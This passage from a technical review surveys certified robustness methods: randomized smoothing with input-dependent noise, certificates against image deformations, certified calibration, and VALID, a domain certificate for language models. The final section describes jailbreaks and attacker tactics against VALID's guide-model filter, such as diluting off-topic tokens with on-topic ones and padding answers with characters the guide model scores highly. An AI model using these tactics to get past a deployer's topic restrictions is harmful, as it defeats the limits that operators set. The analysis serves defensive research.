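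Another objection is that the guarantee holds only for one memory. If two phones run the same classifier but do not share their stored inputs, an image within a radius certified by one phone can receive a different label on the other. The label can also change if a system restarts with an empty memory. A certificate from ordinary smoothing holds on any device at any time, as long as the network and σ stay the same. Alfarra and colleagues include input order, memory and computation among their method's limitations, but do not mention separate devices.

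Súkeník and colleagues consider their last objection probably the most serious. The memory rule enforces the certificates, so it would work equally well with any other radius. They describe a system that classifies images with an ordinary network and assigns every image a radius of 4 or 5. They expect no conflicts among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so nearly every correctly classified image would count as certified at radius 4. By comparison, Alfarra and colleagues' best reported data-dependent result at radius 2.5 is 0.7%.

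Alfarra and colleagues reply that arbitrary radii would give poor certified accuracy. With large radii, later inputs will often fall inside stored balls and either take wrong labels or lose most of their radius, while with small radii the classifier will certify little. This reply holds for a system that receives many similar images, but on a test set without conflicts, large arbitrary radii would not lower certified accuracy. The published evaluation therefore cannot show that the smoothing formula gives better radii than an arbitrary choice.

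### Why the test sets contain no conflicts

Alfarra and colleagues suggest that they found no conflicts because images in high dimensions are far apart compared with the certified radii, which are at most about 4σ. They also expect images that are close together to receive the same label.

The first explanation also shows why the result is weak evidence about attacks. The CIFAR-10 test set contains about 50 million pairs of images, but almost all are pairs of different photographs, whereas an attacker starts from one photograph and stays close to it. A relevant test would alter each image within its certified radius, rerun the search on the altered copy and check whether the label changes.

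There were no conflicts in the experiments of Alfarra and colleagues, so the memory rule changed no labels or radii. Their reported gains in certified accuracy therefore come from using the original formula with a varying σ, a case the 2019 theorem does not cover.

### Locally constant noise levels

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) later removed the need for a memory. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, they proved that σ can vary between inputs if it is constant throughout each certified ball. Suppose σ is constant within a distance R_σ of an image, and the usual formula gives a radius R_c at that σ. Within the smaller of the two distances, the data-dependent classifier matches an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise, so its label cannot change.

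Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed model to establish R_σ. This model, the variance estimator, chooses a noise level from a short list in the same way that an image classifier chooses a label. Its own noise level is fixed at 1.0, so the 2019 theorem applies to it. Certification has four steps:

1. Run the estimator on many noisy copies of the image and take the noise level it chooses most often.
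2. Compute R_σ, the radius within which that choice cannot change.
3. Smooth the image classifier at the chosen noise level and compute R_c.
4. Return the label with the smaller of R_σ and R_c as its radius.

For example, suppose the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with probability 0.9, which gives R_σ = 1.28. If the classifier has p_A = 0.99 at that noise level, R_c and the final radius are both 1.16. If the estimator chose σ = 0.5 with probability only 0.7, R_σ and the final radius would both be 0.52.

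Either model can fail, so each is allowed half of the permitted failure probability of 0.001. This has almost no effect on the radius, reducing a typical one from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies. Sun and colleagues have also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Dual Randomized Smoothing is consistent with the dimension result, which limits certificates that cover two inputs with different noise levels. Inside a ball it certifies, σ is constant, so the ratio σ₁/σ₀ is 1. Outside the ball, σ can jump from 0.25 to 1.0, but R_σ shrinks towards zero near such a jump, so the certified ball never crosses it.

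Sun and colleagues attribute this flexibility to using a proof based on Lipschitz functions instead of the earlier worst-case argument. The locally constant σ matters more than the proof method. Súkeník and colleagues show that when the noise levels differ too much, there are base classifiers whose label changes, so no other proof could certify those cases from p_A alone.

### Results for Dual Randomized Smoothing

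Sun and colleagues compare their method, Dual, with two others. The method by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues uses fixed noise and removes much of it with a diffusion model before classification. Multiscale, by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that gives a certificate. In the tables, the Dual and Multiscale results use networks trained further for each method, while the fixed-noise results use existing networks. All results use 10,000 noisy copies per certificate.

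Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

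Certified accuracy on ImageNet:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The abstract gives gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier input-dependent methods on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are relative gains over Multiscale, and the first two amount to about 6 percentage points each. On ImageNet, the relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 amount to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points. Multiscale does better at radius 0 on both datasets and at radius 2.0 on ImageNet.

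Dual compares less favourably with fixed noise. On ImageNet, fixed noise at σ = 0.5 beats Dual at every listed radius up to 1.5, and fixed noise at σ = 1.0 beats it at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, fixed noise at σ = 0.5 is better at every listed radius up to 1.25. Dual's advantage is that a single classifier can certify both small and large radii, but it is usually somewhat less accurate than the best fixed σ for a given radius.

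Certification took 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for fixed noise. Multiscale took 20.21 seconds on average. Training for ImageNet takes much more computation, since finding the best noise level for each training image occupied 128 graphics processors for 42 hours.

Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with those of Alfarra, Eiras or Súkeník and their colleagues. The published results cannot be compared directly, because the networks and the number of noisy copies differ. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain from data-dependent smoothing would remain with a sound certificate on the same network.

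### The same condition for asymmetric noise

Soundness is also in question when each pixel value has its own noise level, as in ANCER. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends many existing certificates to such noise. It proposes three ways to choose the noise levels and offsets, two of which use neural networks.

Hong and colleagues' general theorem keeps the noise distribution fixed while the input changes from x to x + δ. If a network generated new noise levels for the altered input, the theorem alone would not cover the resulting label. They therefore address the soundness of choosing noise separately for each certification in its own proof.

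## Certificates for deformations, confidence scores and language model outputs

The dispute over data-dependent smoothing does not affect the group's certificates for image deformations, confidence scores and language models. The deformation and confidence certificates use the same noise distribution for every input, and the language model certificate uses no noise.

### DeformRS: noise on the deformation

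Pixel noise cannot certify most rotations, but a single number, the angle, fully describes a rotation. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, therefore add the noise to the angle. The system rotates the image by many random angles between −λ and λ, classifies each rotated copy and averages the class probabilities. The bound has the same form as for uniform pixel noise: the predicted label stays the same for every rotation θ that satisfies

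|θ| ≤ λ(p_A − p_B).

The bound follows from the overlap between two ranges of angles. If an attacker shifts the angle by θ, the random angles run from θ − λ to θ + λ instead of from −λ to λ. The shift replaces a fraction θ/(2λ) of the original range with new angles, so it can lower the top class's probability by at most θ/(2λ) and raise any other class's by at most the same amount. With λ = 36°, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the certified rotation is λ(p_A − p_B) = 36° × 0.7 = 25.2° in either direction.

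Scaling also takes one number. Translation takes two, and a general affine deformation, which can combine rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, takes six. For these, Alfarra and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the numbers and apply the usual Gaussian formula. They compare certified accuracy with that of an earlier smoothing method by Linyi Li and colleagues:

| Dataset and deformation | DeformRS | Li and colleagues |
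|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rotation up to 10° | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 15% | 42.8% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet, translation up to 5 pixels | 48.2% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 91.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 20% | 90.3% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, translation up to 5 pixels | 88.8% | 84.8% |

Each DeformRS figure is the best result over several noise levels, and each deformation has its own trained networks. Alfarra and colleagues attribute the poor ImageNet translation result to the training of the base classifier, which reached only about 52% accuracy without translation. A network trained on affine deformations certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images against any combination of rotation up to 10°, scaling up to 20% and translation up to 5 pixels.

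Alfarra and colleagues also warn that the two methods are not directly comparable, because they assume different attackers. In DeformRS, the attacker changes only the angle by which the system rotates the original image. An attacker who submits an already rotated photograph has more effect, because the system then rotates it a second time. Two rotations of a pixel grid do not give exactly the same image as one, since each rotation blends neighbouring pixels and can cut off corners. The theorem does not cover these differences or changes to pixel brightness.

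A more general version adds noise to the position of every pixel separately, so it covers any deformation, but it certifies only tiny ones. On CIFAR-10 it certified about 60% of images at a radius of 2 pixels, measured as the ℓ2 norm of all pixel movements together. Shifting a whole 32 × 32 image by 2 pixels has a norm of 64, because it moves all 1,024 pixels by 2 each.

### Ensembles of robust classifiers

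*Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) shows that averaging robust classifiers can remove their robustness. If one classifier gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and another gives the reverse, their average is a tie, and the smallest change can decide the label. When all members predict the same class, the ensemble still certifies every perturbation that all of them certify, but it cannot correct a shared mistake. Any gain is small if the members are already robust. The analysis uses Lipschitz bounds, and the paper notes that other certification methods might find larger certified regions.

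### Attacks on confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability that it gives to its predicted class. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Two common measures are:

- **Expected calibration error:** group the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.
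- **Brier score:** take the mean of (c − z)² over all predictions, where z is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

For example, if eight of ten predictions with 80% confidence are correct, the calibration error is zero. The Brier score is 0.16, because it also penalises the two mistakes.

Certifying a model's predicted labels does not protect its calibration. A lender might use a model's confidence to price loans, and an attacker could distort those prices without changing any predicted label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) built such an attack for images. It lowers the probability of the true class step by step and stops before the label changes. This reduces the model's confidence in correct predictions and tends to increase its confidence in wrong ones.

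On an ordinary ImageNet network, changing each pixel value by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%, with no change in accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the damage, but the most harmful version of the attack still raised the error of a network trained that way from 9.0% to 13.5%.

### Certified calibration

The defence starts from a smoothed classifier with a certified radius of at least R. An earlier result by Aounon Kumar and colleagues also limits how far its confidence can move. If the confidence at the original image is z, then anywhere within R it stays between

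Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ).

With z = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the confidence stays between about 0.78 and 0.96. In practice, the range is slightly wider to allow for sampling error.

Emde and colleagues use these ranges to derive an exact formula for the worst Brier score. Since no label can change, the worst case occurs when each correct prediction has its lowest possible confidence and each wrong prediction has its highest. In the example, a correct prediction contributes (1 − 0.78)², or about 0.05, instead of 0.01. A wrong one contributes 0.96², or about 0.92, instead of 0.81. The average of these terms is a guaranteed upper bound on the Brier score.

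The confidences that give the worst Brier score do not always give the worst calibration error, because errors within one bin can cancel. Suppose a bin contains one correct and one wrong prediction, and each confidence can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction has confidence 0.5 and the wrong one has 0.7. The average confidence is then 0.6 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the calibration error is 0.1. If both confidences are 0.7, the calibration error rises to 0.2.

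An attack can also move predictions into other bins, so Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver to search over both bins and confidences. The solver can miss the maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst case, not a guaranteed upper bound. In their tests, it sometimes found errors about 20 percentage points higher than an alternative search.

They also trained networks on images altered to worsen calibration. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1, this lowered the estimated worst-case calibration error from 56% with ordinary adversarial training to 47%, and the certified Brier score from 0.36 to 0.25. The gains were small at radii of 0.2 and below, and on ImageNet they were only 1 to 2 percentage points.

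Both measures cover only the test images whose labels have a certificate at the chosen radius. In the comparison at radius 1, 35% to 38% of the test images were correct and certified. The results therefore do not bound the calibration of the whole system under attack or on future images.

### Domain certification for language models

A company may deploy a language model for a single task, such as health advice, but the model can still write about almost anything. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions, could make a health chatbot explain how to commit tax fraud. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate that limits how likely off-topic answers are. Its bounds hold for every possible prompt, not just those close to a given one. It has no certified radius and does not use randomized smoothing.

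Let M(y|x) be the probability that the system returns exactly the string y in response to the prompt x. Emde and colleagues define two guarantees:

- **Atomic certificate:** for one string y, M(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.
- **Domain certificate:** M(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every string y in a forbidden set F.

The deployer decides what belongs in F. Emde and colleagues suggest including off-topic text that attackers would want or that could cause harm. Love poems might belong in F because generating them uses up computing time, but repeated sentences about the blue sky can be left out.

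### The VALID algorithm

Their algorithm, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the intended domain. G scores an answer without seeing the prompt, so no prompt can change the probability that G assigns to a given string. VALID has four steps:

1. L generates an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The system computes log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) and divides it by N, the number of tokens in y. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model generates.
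3. If the result is at most a threshold k, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise, it discards y and tries again. After T failed attempts, it refuses to answer.

An off-topic answer usually fails because L assigns it a much higher probability than G does. Without dividing by N, a fixed threshold would reject many long on-topic answers, because the logarithm of the ratio tends to grow with length.

The bound follows directly from the test. VALID can return y only if

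L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

The chance that L generates y on any one attempt is L(y|x). If y passes the test, this chance is no larger than the right-hand side, and if y fails, VALID never returns it. Adding up at most T attempts gives

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt. Computing it takes one pass through G and no noisy copies.

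The following example uses ten-token answers, k = 3 and T = 1:

| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token under L | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability per token under G | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| log₂ ratio per token | 1 | 5 |
| Result of the test | accept | reject |
| Bound on M(y\|x) | 2¹⁰ (no restriction) | 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹ |

Without VALID, L would return this off-topic string with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. To make VALID return the same string, an attacker must find a prompt that lowers L's probability of writing it to at most 2⁻³⁰. Allowing five attempts raises the bound to about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

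### How tight the bounds are

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains, using small open models from 2024:

| Domain | L | Size of G | Main off-topic test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text collections |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | Other newsgroup topics and the texts above |
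| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Non-medical questions and answers |

They set k so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic test answers. With this setting, 95% of the off-topic strings in all three domains had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular long string is unlikely, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. For example, if L gives each token a probability of one half, a 34-token string has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰.

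A better measure compares the bound with the probability that L gives the same string under an ordinary prompt. For medical questions, the bound was lower by a factor of 10²⁴ at the median and at least about a million for 99% of the off-topic strings. The comparison may understate the benefit, because a jailbreak could make L much more likely to write the string.

Those strings came from existing datasets, and the results were less consistent for off-topic answers that L generated itself. With 10% of on-topic answers rejected, the median bound was 10³³ times lower than L's own probability, but for a tenth of the answers the bound was at least 10⁸ times higher. With 1% rejected, the median bound was 10¹⁰ times higher than L's probability, so for most answers the certificate showed no improvement over L under an ordinary prompt.

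### The loss of useful answers

A lower k tightens the bound but rejects more good answers. For medical questions, achieving a domain certificate of ε = 10⁻⁵ over the off-topic test strings with a single attempt required rejecting about 15% of on-topic answers.

Emde and colleagues also measured how much certification lowers performance on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research. They counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the written reference answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

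The loss in score was much larger on medical and related science questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1, where there is no guarantee, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. A looser threshold gave 65%. Emde and colleagues attribute the difference to the guide model's training data, which came from PubMedQA and had no MMLU-style questions. A guide model trained on too narrow a sample will reject legitimate answers from the rest of its domain.

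Repeated sampling recovers some of the lost answers. Five attempts roughly halved the rejection rate while raising the bound only fivefold. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of rejection, VALID would reject all five for fewer than one in 10,000 prompts. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that VALID rejects almost every answer to some prompts.

Using the guide model alone would avoid these rejections but give worse answers. In a toy number-sorting task, a small model trained only on the target task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

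### Strings and meanings

The certificate limits the probability of each exact string, but a deployer cares about the total probability of all harmful answers. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this total, because the forbidden set is too large to list. In the ten-token example, each off-topic string has a bound of about 10⁻⁹. If every token had ten possible substitutes, there would be 10¹⁰ versions of the answer, and their bounds would add up to about 9, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

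In the experiments, the domain certificate covers only the strings in a finite test set. For a system that handles ten requests per second, Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ if the deployer can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That calculation applies to a single string, not to all the ways of expressing the same content. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the level that preserved most of the PubMedQA score, the bound would allow that string to be produced up to about 3,000 times a year if every request were an attack.

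An attacker can also mix on-topic tokens into the string. Suppose an answer contains ten of the off-topic tokens from the example and ten on-topic tokens, and their probabilities stay the same. The average log ratio is then (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so VALID accepts the answer. The theorem still holds, but the bound for the longer string is 2⁻²⁰, the same as the probability L gives it, so VALID provides no extra protection.

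Emde and colleagues describe a related attack in which the attacker prompts L to repeat characters to which G assigns high probability. They expect this to be difficult, because the attacker cannot see G's scores and G was not trained on text about, for example, building a bomb.

The guide model G does not see the prompt, which causes another problem. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, and a tax chatbot's guide model may accept it. It would then also accept the same words in reply to "How often should I shower?" Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would give G more information to work with.

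Even a perfect certificate of this kind would not show that on-topic answers are true or safe. A small guide model often cannot distinguish sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings, such as advice to take a drug and advice to avoid it. Emde and colleagues therefore describe VALID as a way to keep a model from discussing other subjects, and think it probably cannot align the model.
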